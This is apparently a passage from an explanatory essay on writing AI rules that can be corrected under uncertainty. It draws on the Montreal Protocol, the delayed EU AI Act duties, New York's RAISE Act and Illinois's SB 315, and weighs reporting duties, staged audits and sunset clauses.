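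The count shows that people often call a warning false when it isn't, but it gives little information about how much harm the errors do. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a rare nerve disorder. The Asilomar scientists, by contrast, lost some research time to a danger that hardly existed, and gained safer laboratories.

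The Montreal Protocol is a better model for acting on incomplete evidence. In 1974 two chemists predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Predictions like this led scientists to look for damage that nobody had yet detected, according to a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway that Casper and colleagues quote. British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were the cause.

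The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also required a scientific review at least every four years and let members tighten the cuts on existing chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. As the evidence grew stronger, members agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. If the prediction of ozone damage had been wrong, they could have stopped after paying for only part of the change.

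This is harder for AI than it was for CFCs. A few companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, and the damage built up over decades. If an AI treaty started with half measures and was reviewed every four years, the length of tasks AI can complete would double 12 times between reviews, assuming the four-month doubling rate continued.

### Three AI laws

Recent AI laws show three ways of dividing decisions between the present and the future.

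| Law | What legislators decided early | What they left for later | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Which uses count as high-risk and what companies must do | Detailed technical standards | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Transparency duties and reporting of safety incidents | Detailed rules, which the state's financial regulator can write | Signed, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
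| Illinois's SB 315 | The full set of duties, including audits | The start of the framework and audit duties, by a year | Signed, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The EU adopted the most detailed rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the final law of 2024 set duties for uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the bodies writing the technical standards fell behind. An amending law took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the duties by 16 months for most high-risk uses and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products.

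The delay corrected a timetable that companies could not easily have met, but it came so late that those that had prepared on time bore costs their slower rivals could postpone. It also left people without the protections for longer. The delay doesn't show that the duties were wrong, because legislators changed the date before anyone had seen how the duties worked in practice.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026. They give the state's financial regulator broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes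 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk notes that the regulator can accept federal standards for these reports, so it can adapt if Congress acts.

The act gives victims no new right to sue. The state can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, so the penalty alone will not deter much.

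The version signed in December also required yearly outside audits, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* said it was then unclear whether that requirement would survive the amendments. It apparently did not, since Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first American law to require such audits. SB 315's audit requirement covers developers of the most advanced models that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

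The duties in Illinois's AI safety law take effect in stages. Disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers start in January 2027, and large developers' safety frameworks and audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill's sponsor said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). But the audits will begin 18 months after the legislature sent the bill to the governor. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it will grow more than 20-fold in that time.

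Federal action could still remove these state rules. President Trump signed an order against restrictive state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the act in court.

### Rules built to be corrected

Legislators who may be wrong about a risk can write a rule that imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small. This applies Collingridge's advice on correctable decisions to the rule itself.

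A reporting duty is usually the cheapest kind of rule. If ten developers each employed five people to write reports, at $300,000 a year per person, the total cost would be $15 million a year. If the reports show little danger, legislators have evidence for repealing the duty. But reports don't prevent harm on their own, and they are useless if nobody in government is qualified to read them.

Staged obligations put off the larger costs. If audits cost each of the ten developers $5 million a year, starting them a year later saves $50 million, and legislators can cancel them if the first reports are reassuring. The delay is a mistake if a year of audits would have prevented more than $50 million in expected harm, which it would if it lowered the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.005 percentage points. Delaying audits therefore makes sense mainly when auditors aren't ready,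 or when the risk is small or still some way off. If legislators cancel the audits, companies lose what they have already spent preparing for them, so deciding early saves companies more than deciding six days before the deadline.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The law's costs then stop without a repeal if the risk proves small, but protection against a real risk can also lapse because legislators are busy or divided. Companies may also put off expensive safety work if they expect the law to expire. Trout recommends a sunset clause for government insurance of AI developers and cites American programmes for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Congress has renewed both repeatedly, the nuclear one since 1957, so an expiry date means legislators must decide again whether to keep a programme, but they may keep renewing it.

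A sunset clause can only remove a rule, while legislators may need to tighten an AI rule quickly. New York's regulator can write new rules without another act, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten their cuts, and an adaptive speed limit would need a regulator with similar powers. If the risk proves small, the agency may still keep unnecessary rules or add new ones. Legislators can limit this problem by giving the agency's powers an expiry date and making it publish the evidence for each change.
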